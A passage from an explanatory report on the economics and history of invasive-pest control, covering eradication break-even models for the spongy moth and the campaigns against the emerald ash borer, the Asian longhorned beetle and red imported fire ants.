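The simplified formula can include a probability *p* that eradication works. Suppose crews pay the full cost *Ex* whatever happens. If they succeed, they gain everything that eradication offers over slowing the spread. If they fail, they have achieved nothing and fall back on slowing the front from where it stood. An attempt is then worth making if:

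*x*(*E* − *pD*/*a*) < *p*(*Dv*/*a*² + *C*(*v*)/*a*)

An even chance of success cuts the moth's break-even distance from 63 kilometres to about 26 at a discount rate of 4 percent, and from 12 to about 6 at 10 percent. The distance shrinks by more than half because the even chance halves every expected gain, including the damage avoided on land already infested, but doesn't reduce the cost.

An even chance is a reasonable assumption. In Liebhold and Kean's data, 53 percent of attempts to eradicate forest insects succeeded, or 71 percent if attempts with unknown outcomes are excluded. But most of those campaigns targeted small colonies, so the chance of eradicating an insect along a long front would almost certainly be lower. In practice *p* falls as *x* rises, so a planner who uses the success rate from small colonies will overestimate the distance.

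Whether eradication is worth attempting depends heavily on what happens if it fails. Suppose a failed campaign discredits the whole effort so badly that nobody pays to slow the spread afterwards. At 4 percent, the attempt would then need at least a 73 percent chance of success to be a better choice than slowing the moth's spread, even if the infested strip were very narrow. An agency that tries to eradicate a pest should therefore keep a barrier zone available as a fallback and set aside money for it.

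Slowing the spread is uncertain too, although in the model spending *C*(*v*) produces an exact speed. In the flour beetle experiment, White and Hastings found that total numbers varied most under the weakest management. Relative to the average, the variation was 35 percent larger with no removal than under the most intensive treatment. If a government spends little on a barrier, the invasion may advance less predictably as well as faster.

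### Do the predicted costs match the real ones?

Slow the Spread has held the moth to an average of 2.6 kilometres a year, somewhat slower than the model's best speed. This agreement is limited evidence for the model, because the programme's official target was only 7.8 kilometres a year. Comparing costs is a stricter test of the model.

Between 2000 and 2020 the programme cost about $4,100 a year per kilometre of front. For a front advancing 3.43 kilometres a year, the 1998 cost curve predicts an annual cost of $21,600 per kilometre. American consumer prices rose by about a third between 1998 and 2010, the middle of the period, so the prediction in 2010 dollars is about $28,900 per kilometre, or $80 million a year for the whole front. The programme spent a seventh of that and held the front to a slower speed, for which the curve predicts about $133 million a year.

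Measuring the front differently doesn't close the gap between the actual and predicted costs. The $4,100 comes from dividing by the length of the action area's winding inner edge, which is longer than the model's smooth front, so it understates the cost per kilometre. But even with a straight line from the Minnesota shore of Lake Superior to the Virginia coast, about 1,700 kilometres, the average budget of $11.3 million works out to $6,600 per kilometre, still less than a quarter of the prediction.

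Cheaper treatment with synthetic scent explains part of the difference. If the fungus, summer heat and farmland would have slowed the moth's spread anyway, the programme also slowed it less than the model assumed.

Putting the programme's real speed and cost into the simplified formula, at 1998 prices and a discount rate of 4 percent, lowers the break-even distance from 63 to about 32 kilometres. Slowing the spread turned out to be good value, so eradication has to be cheaper to compete with it. But better tools probably made eradication cheaper too. If *E* had fallen by a third, to about $20,500, the distance would be back at 63 kilometres. The 1998 method holds up better than its numbers, and anyone who applies the 62-kilometre figure to another species, or even to the moth today, is relying on prices from the 1990s.

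### Fast growth and rising costs

*The Economics of Controlling a Biological Invasion* (Olson and Roy, 2003) describes an invasion only by its size, which can be an area or a number of individuals, whereas Sharov and Liebhold use the position of its edge. In each period a planner removes some of the invader, and whatever remains does damage and then grows. The planner tries to minimise the discounted sum of removal costs and damage.

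They conclude that fast growth strengthens the case for eradication. Suppose, as an invented example, that clearing an infested hectare costs $1,000 this year or next, and the discount rate is 4 percent. If the invader grows by 10 percent a year, a hectare left alone becomes 1.1 hectares, and clearing them next year costs $1,100, or $1,058 in present value. Waiting therefore costs more than acting now, even before counting any damage. If the invader grows by only 2 percent a year, clearing next year costs $981 in present value, so clearing now pays only if it prevents at least $19 of damage in the meantime.

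Olson and Roy show that if growth outpaces the discount rate in this way at every size below some level, it is optimal to eradicate any invasion below that level, even if the damage is very low. This assumes that the invader is worth controlling at all, since a planner who would never clear the hectare saves nothing by clearing it early. They note that their result reverses a familiar one about fish and forests, that a resource is worth conserving if it grows faster than the discount rate.

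If removal gets more expensive per individual as the population shrinks, it may be best to leave a small population alone, let it grow until removal is cheaper, and then reduce it again. Olson and Roy suggest that this may help explain why some programmes alternate between inaction and intense control. They also find that eradication can make sense for small and large invasions but not for medium-sized ones. A planner therefore can't always assume that there is a single break-even size below which eradication is the right choice.

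Their model leaves out reinvasion, as they acknowledge. A planner can roughly correct for this by adding the yearly chance of reinvasion to the discount rate when valuing cleared land. With a discount rate of 4 percent and a 6 percent yearly chance that the moth returns permanently, the damage avoided on a square kilometre is worth $3,800 instead of $9,500. This is one reason eradication makes more sense in Oregon than beside an infested forest in Ohio.

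Cacho (2005), in *Invasive Species in Aquatic Ecosystems*, put numbers into a similar model, for a hypothetical invader with 100 hectares at risk and a discount rate of 6 percent. He calculated a *switching point*, the largest invasion that a planner should eradicate. A slow invader would fill the area in 50 years and a fast one in 20. With a control cost of $240 a hectare, the switching points are:

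| Damage per hectare | Slow invader | Fast invader |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | 0 ha | 17 ha |
| $5 | 0 ha | 23 ha |
| $7.50 | 32 ha | 36 ha |
| $10 | 50 ha | 45 ha |
| $15 | 85 ha | 62 ha |
| $20 | 100 ha | 78 ha |

When damage is low, only the fast-growing invader is worth eradicating, and only while it is small. But the planner should keep trying to eradicate the slow-growing invader when damage is high, even after the fast-growing one is no longer worth eradicating. So Olson and Roy's conclusion about fast growth holds best for invasions caught early.

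Cacho also suggests reading such a table backwards. A manager who can't say what a reef or a wetland is worth can look up the damage at which eradication would break even, then judge whether the true figure is higher. For a fast-spreading invader that already covers 50 hectares and costs $160 a hectare to control, the break-even damage is $7.50. However, the planner in Cacho's model lets the invader spread above the switching point, because the model has no map and so can't represent slowing the invasion front.

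### When the uninfested land runs out

The rule for the best speed assumes endless forest ahead of the front. Sharov's 2004 paper *Bioeconomics of managing the spread of exotic pest species with barrier zones*, his second with that title, restates the rule for an endless strip and shows how to estimate the cost of slowing the spread from a model in which isolated colonies appear beyond the front. Where the land at risk is limited, net benefits can again have two peaks. The planner has to compare net benefits at both peaks, because a small change of target away from either one reduces them, even if the other peak is higher.

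Doing nothing eventually becomes the best strategy, but Sharov found that slowing the spread brings benefits even when only a relatively small area remains uninfested. Using the 1998 cost curve and a discount rate of 4 percent, slowing the moth still pays comfortably with 200 kilometres of forest ahead of the front, at a target spread rate of about 4 kilometres a year. With 100 kilometres left, it barely breaks even, and the best target is about 8 kilometres a year. At the programme's actual costs, slowing the moth would pay for longer.

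### Where to treat

Spatial models also account for the shape of the invasion. Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2012), in *Optimal spatial control of biological invasions*, modeled an invader spreading across a two-dimensional landscape and looked for the cheapest pattern of control over space and time. They found that it can be best to shorten the invasion's exposed edge, because a shorter edge costs less to contain over the long run. Managers can do this by removing part of the invasion, using features of the landscape, or even letting the invader spread into a corner that would be expensive to defend.

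A conference version of the same work, *Optimal control of spatial-dynamic processes* (2010), adds that managers should concentrate on slowing the invader in the direction where it could do the most damage in the long run, which may not be where it is doing the most damage now. The 1998 model uses a single value of *D* for the whole front, so it doesn't distinguish between directions. Managers should spend more on a kilometre of front that faces a large oak forest than on one that faces cornfields.

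All of these calculations assume that the planner knows the invasion's size, but the size at discovery depends on how hard somebody was looking. Epanchin-Niell, Haight and colleagues worked out how much to spend on searching when new populations keep arriving in unknown places. The best effort depends on how fast populations establish and grow, how reliably a trap detects them, and what searching, eradication and damage cost. Epanchin-Niell reports that a well-designed trapping programme for wood borers and bark beetles in New Zealand could cut long-term costs by 40 percent compared with having none. Spending on traps can keep an invasion below its break-even size, and may be a better use of money than a large eradication campaign later.

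Managers must also decide which side of the front to treat. Lampert and Liebhold (2023), in *Optimizing the use of suppression zones for containment of invasive species*, developed an algorithm that searches for the most cost-effective way to allocate treatment across a landscape. The best strategy often included eradicating the pest in the area it had not yet invaded, much as Slow the Spread does with isolated colonies. Under some conditions it also included a *suppression zone* between the invaded and uninvaded areas, where crews thin out the pest without trying to eliminate it.

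Thinning out an established population can make eradication ahead of the front cheaper, even if the population recovers, because fewer insects leave to found colonies. This works best when the treatment kills a fixed share of the insects present, as a pesticide does, because the same spraying then kills more insects where they are dense. The pest also has to disperse far enough, and its Allee effect must not be too strong. The spongy moth's pronounced Allee effect and the use of mating disruption, a treatment for sparse populations, both favour Slow the Spread's practice of treating ahead of the front. For a pest that can start a colony from very few individuals, treating some of the land it already occupies could be more worthwhile.

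## Emerald ash borer: eradication and quarantine both given up

Slow the Spread depends on finding spongy moth colonies while they are small. Nobody has found a reliable way to do that with the emerald ash borer, a metallic green beetle from eastern Asia that kills nearly every North American ash tree it infests. American governments tried to eradicate the borer but had given up by 2009. The federal quarantine lasted until January 2021.

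### Ten years unnoticed

The borer spends most of its life inside the tree. Females lay their eggs in cracks in the bark, and the larvae bore through it and feed on the tissue that carries nutrients along the trunk. Their tunnels eventually cut off the supply. The tree shows no symptoms for at least a year after the attack. Then its upper branches start to die back, and most infested trees die within two to four years. The adults, small enough to fit on a penny, leave the tree through D-shaped holes about 3 millimetres wide.

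Ash trees around Detroit were dying for several years before anyone worked out why. People blamed a native borer or ash yellows, a disease with similar symptoms. The Lansing State Journal's *Battle of the Ash Borer* describes how, in June 2001, an arborist asked Dave Roberts, a plant pathologist at Michigan State University, to visit a condominium development where every ash was in decline.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later examined the delay in *Invasive Forest Pests* (2006). It reported that the state's forest health staff had concentrated on state-owned forest and paid little attention to suburban trees. Agricultural inspectors did examine the dying trees, but they came in the autumn, after the adults had stopped flying, and missed the exit holes. State and university officials finally found the insect in June 2002 and sent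 a specimen to an expert in Slovakia, who identified it. Russia had a similar delay. The borer turned up near Moscow in 2003 but was not officially identified until 2005, according to *Emerald ash borer biology and invasion history* (Haack, Baranchikov and colleagues, 2015).

Tree rings show how long the beetle had been spreading before anyone noticed it. A tree adds one ring a year, and trees in the same region share a pattern of wide and narrow rings, so researchers can date a dead tree's last ring by matching its pattern against that of living trees. Siegert, McCullough and colleagues (2014), in *Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicenter and early spread of emerald ash borer*, used this method to map ash deaths across more than 15,000 square kilometres of southeastern Michigan. They found that the borer had killed trees there as early as 1997. Since a population needs several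 years to grow large enough to kill trees, they concluded that the borer had arrived by 1992 or 1993, and perhaps earlier.

Even after officials had identified the beetle, they had no good way to find it, and no lure worked as well as the scent used to trap spongy moths. Crews instead made "trap trees" by stripping a band of bark from healthy ashes, hoping the stressed trees would give off chemicals that attract the beetle. Later they felled each tree and peeled it to look for larvae. Michigan set 10,500 trap trees in 2005. Even at the highest density that scientific advisers recommended, there was only about one per square mile, and officials weren't certain that trap trees attracted more beetles than untouched ones.

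A baited trap developed in 2007 helped somewhat, but many of the infestations it revealed were already old. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency in charge of the response, reports in *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) that, in its experience, the borer has typically been in an area for at least three to five years when a survey first finds it there.

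### Cutting down the ash

APHIS consulted an advisory group within weeks of the discovery. In July and August 2002 the group advised that eradication was not viable because the borer was already too widespread, and that it would make sense only if Canada attempted it too. The group recommended slowing the spread while researchers looked for better tools. But in October a separate science panel called for urgent action to contain the beetle, reduce its numbers and ultimately eradicate it, warning that North America might otherwise lose ash as a landscape and forest tree.

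The governments tried to eradicate the borer, usually by cutting down every ash within half a mile (800 metres) of an infested tree, then chipping and burning the wood. By 2006 they had cut down hundreds of thousands of trees in Michigan, Ohio and Indiana. They no longer expected to rid southeastern Michigan of the borer, and aimed to contain it in the state's Lower Peninsula while eradicating it from Ohio and Indiana.

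This plan relied on the Lower Peninsula having water on most sides. Crews concentrated on three "gateways": the land border with Ohio and Indiana, the Straits of Mackinac in the north, and the St. Clair River, which separates Michigan from Ontario. The beetle had already reached all three and crossed some of them.

The programme soon ran short of money, receiving about half of what its managers said they needed in fiscal 2005 and less than a third in 2006. Michigan had completed or begun cutting at only 3 of 15 infested sites in its northern and southern gateways. Ohio had finished 6 of the 11 sites it had mapped. By then USDA had budgeted more than $420 million for three forest pests, with $249 million going to the Asian longhorned beetle and about $170 million to the ash borer and sudden oak death, a tree disease, combined. GAO interviewed 12 officials and scientists involved with the ash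 borer, and none believed it could be eradicated with the knowledge and effort then available.

More money would have let crews finish those sites, but the half-mile radius was probably too small for infestations that surveyors found so late. If a colony spread 1 kilometre a year for three years before anyone noticed it, crews would have to clear a 3-kilometre radius, an area about 14 times as large as the half-mile circle. GAO cites an estimate that established populations spread 5 to 10 miles a year. At 5 miles a year, the same delay would make the area 900 times as large as the half-mile circle.

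Maryland offers a better test of the method because inspectors there found the beetle within months. In the spring of 2003 a Michigan nursery evaded the quarantine and shipped infested ash trees to a nursery in Prince George's County, where a state inspector found them in August. The Maryland Department of Natural Resources' *Maryland Emerald Ash Borer Long-term Management Plan* (2017) reports that in 2004 crews removed more than 1,100 ash trees on 500 acres around the Maryland nursery, as well as landscaping ashes from nearby communities. They then monitored the area for three years.

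The campaign appeared to have worked until August 2006, when staff stripped the bark from monitoring trees near the original site and found larvae. A survey found a heavily infested tree just outside the half-mile radius. In 2007 the state extended the radius to a mile and a half, which made the area nine times as large, and removed every ash more than an inch thick. In 2008 the borer appeared in the next county to the south.

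Maryland stopped trying to eradicate the emerald ash borer in August 2009. By then crews had removed over 42,000 trees on about 17,000 acres, almost 40 times as many trees as in the first cut. Infestations were also multiplying in neighbouring states, so clearing Prince George's County would not have kept the beetle out of Maryland for long.

Although eradication failed, the cutting may have slowed the beetle. Between 2003 and 2008 it spread by an average of only 1 kilometre a year, which the state attributes to its "aggressive eradication efforts". Young colonies may spread slowly anyway, so the cutting may not be the only reason. From 2009 to 2011 the spread accelerated, and the scattered pattern of new finds suggests that people were transporting infested wood.

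Canada tried to stop the beetle by felling the ash trees in a strip of southwestern Ontario ahead of the known infestation. The strip did not contain it, and by 2008 the borer was in Quebec. In the United States, APHIS's October 2008 background page, *Emerald Ash Borer*, describes the half-mile cuts in the past tense. The strategy by then consisted of surveys, restrictions on moving wood and campaigns to stop people from travelling with firewood.

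### The federal quarantine, 2003 to 2021

The federal quarantine began in October 2003 with 13 counties in Michigan. It restricted shipments of ash nursery trees, ash logs and lumber, and all hardwood firewood across state lines. Businesses needed federal or state approval to ship these goods out of the area.

Firewood was the hardest to control because people took it to campsites and summer homes. State and federal officials checked cars at highway rest stops, and Michigan posted inspectors at the Mackinac Bridge. Officials believed these checks reduced the movement of firewood but conceded that they could not stop all of it.

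The quarantined area grew every time surveyors found the beetle somewhere new. In fiscal 2016 alone, APHIS issued 16 orders to enlarge it, one of which added 44 counties. In January 2006 the infested area, including the part in Ontario, was about 40,000 square miles. By September 2018 the quarantine covered more than 1,100 counties and almost 880,000 square miles, over a quarter of the contiguous United States. If both areas had been circles, the edge would have advanced about 33 miles a year, more than three times the upper estimate for the beetle's natural spread.

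That speed is only a rough estimate, because the quarantine included some land without beetles and surveys were still finding infestations that had existed in 2006. But the speed fits the other evidence that people carried the beetle long distances.

APHIS proposed ending the quarantine in September 2018. Of the 146 comments it received, 25 supported the proposal as written. It published the final rule on 15 December 2020, and the rule took effect on 14 January 2021. APHIS said it had been unable to prevent the beetle's spread and had never released any area from quarantine. The law allowed it to regulate only interstate commerce, so its rules did not cover a camper's firewood, wood that stayed within a state, or the beetles' own flight. Surveys found infestations years after they began, so the quarantine boundary always lagged behind the beetle's actual range.

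The agency also wanted to use the money elsewhere. Congress funds work on the ash borer, the Asian longhorned beetle and the spongy moth through the same budget line, so inspecting sawmills for ash borers competes for money with programmes that have a better chance of success. APHIS had made this argument as early as its fiscal 2013 budget request, where it also called biological control the most promising long-term option.

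The announcement still used the phrase "management and containment", but the federal government had given up containment as well as eradication. Without official control, the borer no longer counted as a quarantine pest under the IPPC's rules. If port inspectors identify an ash borer on imported wood, APHIS no longer acts unless a state has successfully petitioned it to keep infested goods out. Canada announced that it would treat the whole United States as infested, including areas where nobody had found the beetle.

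States could keep their own rules, but some followed the federal government and dropped them. Kansas lifted its quarantines in ten counties on 1 March 2021, as announced in the Kansas Department of Agriculture's *Kansas Management Plan for Emerald Ash Borer Will Change in 2021*.

### What the objectors said

The western states had the strongest objection. The Rocky Mountains and the Great Plains, where ash is scarce, separated them from the infested area. They expected the beetle to cross only if people carried it, and the quarantine restricted at least some of that traffic. They also warned that many of their ash trees grow along rivers, where losing them could increase flooding.

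APHIS agreed that the mountains and plains could slow natural spread significantly, and that the borer might reach a western state sooner without federal rules. But it said the added risk was hard to quantify, and it expected a widespread pest to eventually spread throughout its host's range. It also noted that western states could write their own regulations. APHIS knew of no study of the likely damage in the West, and it refused to delay the rule to wait for one.

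The beetle's eventual arrival is a weak argument for letting it come sooner. Containing a pest should be cheapest where a barrier already stops most natural spread, because managers then have to control only the spread caused by people. But the federal quarantine may not have controlled that spread very well. The borer was found in Oregon in 2022, and because surveys usually find it late, it had probably arrived before the quarantine ended.

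Some commenters proposed keeping the restrictions only along the edge of the infested area. APHIS replied that it had tried this in 2012, when it allowed free movement within the connected quarantined area and shifted resources to the outlying parts, and that the beetle had continued to spread. Other commenters feared a patchwork of state firewood rules and pointed out that the federal rules also blocked other firewood pests. APHIS answered that a national heat-treatment rule would be unworkable for northern producers in winter and would still not reach campers. It had helped state regulators write a model rule that each state could adopt.

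Several tribal nations objected because ash is central to their crafts, economies or religious traditions. APHIS did not change the rule, but it had held a workshop for nine tribes on finding the beetle and choosing which trees to protect, and it promised more.

APHIS was less convincing about how far the beetle spreads unaided. It cited research suggesting that a mated female can fly up to 12.5 miles a day, and reasoned that some might fly more than 100 miles in a lifetime. Those figures are for exceptional beetles. The populations that researchers tracked spread much more slowly, at 1 kilometre a year early in Maryland's invasion and 5 to 10 miles a year in the estimate GAO cites. If APHIS overestimated natural spread, stricter limits on human transport of the beetle could achieve more than it assumed.

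### Wasps, insecticide and living with the beetle

APHIS now aims to keep ash as part of the North American landscape rather than to keep the beetle out of particular counties. Its main tool is releasing four species of tiny stingless wasps. A female wasp lays her egg in an ash borer, and the larva that hatches feeds on the borer and kills it.

By December 2020 the agency and its partners had released more than 8 million wasps in 30 states and found their offspring in 22, according to APHIS's *Changes in the Approach toward Fighting the Emerald Ash Borer*. The total has since passed 9 million. USDA has recorded releases in 491 of more than 1,487 infested counties, about a third, and in fiscal 2025 it supplied wasps to 136 sites.

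The wasps can suppress the borer but can't contain it, because they can't reproduce without it and so can't establish themselves ahead of the invasion. They may preserve the ash species by protecting saplings, but that protection comes too late for the large trees that a city has to remove.

Owners can save individual large ash trees with insecticide if they repeat the treatment at least every two years. This can make sense for a street tree, but the Forest Service estimates that the country's forests contain about 8 billion ash trees, and APHIS considers treating all of them impracticable.

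A pilot project in Michigan called SLAM ("slow ash mortality") tried an approach between protecting single trees and treating whole forests. Crews used insecticide, destroyed trap trees with the larvae inside, and removed other ash trees in which the beetle could breed. The project aimed to keep the local beetle population low for longer, so that fewer trees died each year and owners had more time to prepare.

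The borer is now in 37 states, only two more than when APHIS published its final rule in 2020. That small increase isn't evidence that the quarantine was useless, because most eastern states already had the beetle by then and a count of states doesn't measure how fast it is spreading within them.

### Could slowing the spread still have paid?

One commenter told APHIS that it had no way to know the full effect of its quarantine. The agency replied that it didn't need to, because the growth from 13 counties to more than 1,100 reliably showed that the programme had not prevented the spread. That growth is good evidence that containment failed, but it doesn't show whether the quarantine slowed the spread, or by how much. In the final rule, APHIS accepts that regulation "may slow the spread" and that any delay would be temporary.

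A delay could still have been valuable. In 2020 known infestations covered just over 27 percent of the native ash range in the contiguous states, so a large part of the range had no known beetles. The Forest Service had estimated that removing and replacing dead ash trees in towns and suburbs could cost about $7 billion over 25 years. (Larger figures are also in circulation, such as $20 billion to $60 billion for urban ash and $25.1 billion for eastern ash timber. They give the value of all the trees at risk, which isn't the same as the cost of an invasion.)

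If the estimated $7 billion cost were spread evenly over the 25 years and discounted at 4 percent a year, its present value would be about $4.4 billion, and delaying all of it by one year would save about $170 million. By 2020 many towns had already paid, so only part of that saving was still available. APHIS estimated that ending the quarantine would save businesses $18.8 million a year, mostly on treating pallets, wood chips and mulch.

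If half of the $7 billion in damage was still to come in 2020, on a similar schedule, a year of quarantine would have needed to delay it by less than three months to cover those business costs. If only a tenth was still to come, even stopping the beetle for the whole year would not quite have covered them. The calculation leaves out the agency's own spending, which would weaken the case for the quarantine, and damage to forests, which would strengthen it.

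APHIS didn't estimate how much its rules were delaying the borer, so its decision to drop them rests on a judgement that the delay was close to zero. That may be right, given how much traffic the rules missed. Hope and co-authors concluded in a 2021 economic study that slowing the borer's spread in Canada was worth the cost. But a programme like the one for the spongy moth would have had to find sparse colonies first, and nobody had an affordable way to do that for the ash borer.

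### Why the Asian longhorned beetle is still worth eradicating

The Asian longhorned beetle also bores into hardwood trees and probably also arrived from Asia in wooden packing material. It had been infesting trees in New York for about ten years when a homeowner noticed strange holes in one of his trees in 1996, so it had about the same head start as the ash borer. Researchers had no effective lure for it in 2006 either. Yet USDA is still eradicating it, with considerable success.

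| | Asian longhorned beetle | Emerald ash borer |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Up to 1½ inches long, black with white spots | About ½ inch long, metallic green |
| Exit hole | Round, wider than a pencil | D-shaped, 3–4 mm wide |
| Natural spread | Very slow; adults tend to stay on the same tree | Estimated 5–10 miles a year |
| Extent by early 2006 | At most 183 square miles under quarantine | More than 40,000 square miles infested |
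| Trees removed | About 190,000 in the four states still under quarantine | Hundreds of thousands in three states by 2006 |
| Places cleared | 13 | None released from federal quarantine |

The main difference between the two beetles is how fast they spread. After going unnoticed for a similar time, the longhorned beetle occupied tens of square miles and the ash borer thousands. In terms of the break-even calculation, the longhorned beetle infestations were still small enough to eradicate when people found them, while the ash borer's had very probably passed that point. The longhorned beetle is also easier to spot, and GAO reports that public sightings led to the discovery of infestations in Illinois, New Jersey and New York.

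The longhorned beetle could also do more damage, because it can attack roughly 30 percent of the trees in the United States, whereas the ash borer mainly threatens ash. USDA's worst case for the longhorned beetle is the loss of forest trees worth more than $2 trillion. Even if that figure is far too high, it helps explain why the government keeps paying for a campaign that has taken much longer than planned.

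In 2006 managers expected to finish eradicating the beetle in Illinois in 2008, New Jersey in 2011 and New York by 2014, or as late as 2020 if funding stayed low. A funding shortfall in 2002 had already led to the cancellation of contracts for tree removal and for insecticide treatments, which must continue for three years to work. USDA has since declared the beetle eradicated from Chicago and from its New Jersey sites, but it is still finding infested trees on Long Island. It has also had to begin new campaigns, including ones in Ohio in 2011 and South Carolina in 2020.

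Ohio seems to be nearing the end. In fiscal 2025, crews surveyed about 250,000 trees there and found 37 newly infested, and USDA released 5.2 square miles from quarantine. South Carolina is much further behind. Crews surveyed about 85,500 trees, many in hard-to-reach wetlands, and USDA reports 777 infested trees found in the state that year.

In August 2025 they also found an infestation of 50 trees in Mount Pleasant, 15 to 20 miles east of the main South Carolina quarantine area. The beetle seldom leaves its tree and is unlikely to have flown that far, so people probably moved infested wood. Crews can still remove 50 trees, but they now also have to search the land between the two infestations and find out where else the wood went.

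## Red imported fire ants in the United States: from eradication to quarantine

The red imported fire ant, a stinging species from South America, is far more mobile than the Asian longhorned beetle. It flies to mate and travels in potted plants, soil and hay. In 1957 the federal government and the southern states set out to eradicate it with insecticide, much of it dropped from aircraft. They had given up on eradication by 1971, and in 1978 they lost their main insecticide. The ant is still established in the South, under a federal quarantine that dates from 1958.

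### How the ant returns to cleared land

Two species of imported fire ant entered the country through the port of Mobile, Alabama. The black one came first, around 1918. Williams's *The Development of Toxic Baits* dates the arrival of the red one to the 1930s. Entomologists classed them as one species until 1972, so the early figures for the invasion include both.

Allen (1958), in *History of the Imported Fire Ant in the Southeast*, repeats an estimate that the ants spread by less than a mile a year until 1932 and by one to three miles a year until 1950. Then the infested area grew from two or three million acres to 20 or 30 million in eight years. Much of that growth probably came from isolated colonies that earlier shipments of soil and nursery plants had started. Nursery surveys between 1949 and 1953 had shown that infested plants were leaving the Mobile area for much of the Southeast.

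A colony starts with one mated queen. According to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *The Imported Fire Ant* (1963), she sheds her wings, digs a chamber a few inches down, seals the entrance and raises her first workers alone, which takes about a month. An average nest eventually holds about 100,000 ants. Some nests have many queens, and Jouvenaz notes that this form lives at higher densities.

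Several of these habits protect the ant from poison. A founding queen does not look for food, so she never picks up bait. Established colonies move through the soil to escape drought, floods and extreme temperatures (eXtension, *Imported Fire Ant History*), so they may not be feeding at the surface when a crew treats the land. Queens can also fly in from untreated land nearby. Drees (2014), in *How to Plan, Implement, and Evaluate a Spot-Eradication Program*, advises against attempting eradication unless the nearest other infestation is at least 2 to 5 miles away, or farther where the prevailing wind could carry queens in.

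### Eradication or containment?

Documents from the time indicate that the 1957 programme aimed to eradicate imported fire ants. In March 1957 the Southern Plant Board, which represented ten states, asked for a joint programme leading to the ant's "eventual eradication". Congress provided money that autumn, and in 1963 USDA was still listing the steps it would take "to accomplish ultimate eradication". *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) instead describes the programme's objective as "control and containment" of the ant within the range it then occupied. That paper was written after USDA had rejected eradication as a goal, so the earlier documents are better evidence of the original aim.

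Not everyone believed in the goal even then. Allen, a biologist in Alabama's conservation department, thought large landowners had pressed for the programme to get a federal subsidy for controlling a nuisance. The first plan in Alabama was to treat all infested land, whoever owned it. By October 1958 the state no longer expected to treat much woodland, and farmers could spread free insecticide on their own fields instead of paying a dollar an acre. Allen concluded that the programme was now "a control program, pure and simple".

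USDA's 1963 plan followed the logic of stratified dispersal. Crews would eradicate outlying infestations first, push the edge of the infested region inward, and suppress the ants within the region to protect clean land. Meanwhile, a quarantine would keep people from carrying ants to new places.

### From heptachlor to mirex

The campaign began with heptachlor and dieldrin, long-lasting insecticides that kill ants on contact. The standard dose of heptachlor was 2 pounds an acre, which USDA later cut to 1¼ pounds and then to two applications of a quarter of a pound each.

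In 1961 its scientists found a much better treatment in *mirex*, a slow-acting poison that they dissolved in soybean oil and soaked into ground corncobs. Worker ants carried the bait home and fed it to the queen and larvae before it took effect. An acre needed only 3.4 grams of the poison. Banks, Lofgren and colleagues (1964), in *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies*, tested the bait from the air on 960 acres of varied land. They counted 750 colonies on 33 observation plots before treatment and one colony eight months after.

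The campaign as a whole did far worse. John Quarles, deputy administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gave its record to Congress in a hearing published as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Fire Ant Eradication Program* (1975). The programme spent $24.7 million between 1957 and 1963, while the infested area grew by 11 million acres. It later treated up to 14.5 million acres a year with mirex. The infested area still grew from 26 million acres in 1959 to more than 126 million. (USDA was already using the 126 million figure in 1971, so the ant had probably spread further by the time Quarles spoke.)

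By Williams's count, crews treated more than 140 million acres with mirex between 1962 and 1978. That total includes repeat treatments of the same land, so it doesn't mean that they covered the ants' whole range.

In *Control of a Mobile Pest*, Carlson (1975) tested whether the treatments had slowed the ant's spread. For each of nine states, he compared the yearly growth of the infested area between 1958 and 1973 with the acreage treated in the previous two years, allowing for growth slowing as suitable land fills up. He found a statistically significant slowing effect only in North Carolina, Mississippi and Arkansas, near the ant's northern limit. He found no sign that treatment had slowed the ant's westward spread in Texas or southward spread in Florida.

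A modest effect from treatment could easily go undetected in fourteen years of data per state, but an effect large enough to lead to eradication should have been visible. In Alabama the infested area even appeared to grow faster after treatment. Carlson suspected this was because inspectors looked harder there.

### The arithmetic of repeated treatment

A bait that killed all but one colony in 750 still failed to clear the South. In 1972, Lofgren and Weidhaas examined whether eradication was theoretically possible. Drees uses a worked example, with his own figures, to show what eradication would require.

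He imagines an infested square 5 miles on a side, or 16,000 acres, with 40 nests an acre. That makes 640,000 nests. If each treatment kills 90 percent, a tenth survive each time, and after *n* treatments the expected number left is:

640,000 × 0.1ⁿ

Six treatments leave an average of 0.64 nests. If nests survive independently of one another, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one remains. Drees therefore calls for eight treatments, which leave an average of 0.006 nests, or less than a 1 percent chance of a survivor. At $11.50 an acre per treatment, clearing the square costs $1.47 million.

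A slightly less effective treatment makes the job much longer:

| Nests killed by each treatment | Expected nests left after 8 treatments | Treatments needed to match Drees's result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.006 | 8 |
| 85% | 0.16 | 10 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 12 |
| 70% | 42 | 16 |

If the surviving nests double in number between treatments, killing 90 percent each time reduces the total by only 80 percent, and the crew needs 12 treatments instead of 8.

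Missed land is a worse problem because repeating the treatment doesn't solve it. If crews always skip the same 1 percent of the square, perhaps around ponds or on the land of someone who refuses treatment, 6,400 nests survive however many times they treat the rest. Reinvasion also keeps the population from reaching zero. If 100 new nests appear between treatments and each treatment kills 90 percent of nests, the number eventually settles at about 11 just after each treatment and 111 just before the next.

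With the 1964 trial's result, the same formula shows why USDA was optimistic. If one nest in 750 survives each treatment, three treatments are enough for Drees's square. Even on 126 million acres with 40 nests per acre, or about 5 billion nests, four treatments would leave an expected 0.016 of a nest. A larger area alone adds few treatments because each one removes the same fraction of the remaining nests.

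But the crews would have had to treat everywhere faster than the ants could return. At 14.5 million acres a year, a single pass over 126 million acres would have taken almost nine years. Carlson reports that the programme had not treated the major southern towns, and that 29 percent of the land treated in 1972 had no mounds. About 33 years after the 1964 trial, extension scientists were assuming that treatment killed 90 percent of the ants, rather than 99.9 percent.

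Mirex may not have been so reliable in ordinary use either. In an article for the Texas Observer (1976), a farmer who opposed the spraying cites an EPA entomologist's testimony about three laboratory colonies fed only mirex bait for two days. Two died, but the third was completely normal ten months later. Three colonies are too few to estimate a survival rate. The entomologist also cited a study in which well-fed colonies didn't pass the bait around the nest, so mirex would probably work less well on good pasture, where the ants have plenty of other food.

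### Poison in fish, cattle and people

Heptachlor killed wildlife in the first years of the campaign. In 1963 the USDA Agricultural Research Service conceded some losses but called them temporary and "never extensive". Alabama's conservation department had complained in 1958 of widespread damage to wildlife and domestic animals. Farmers who joined the programme that year had to sign away any claim against the agriculture department for harm from the insecticide.

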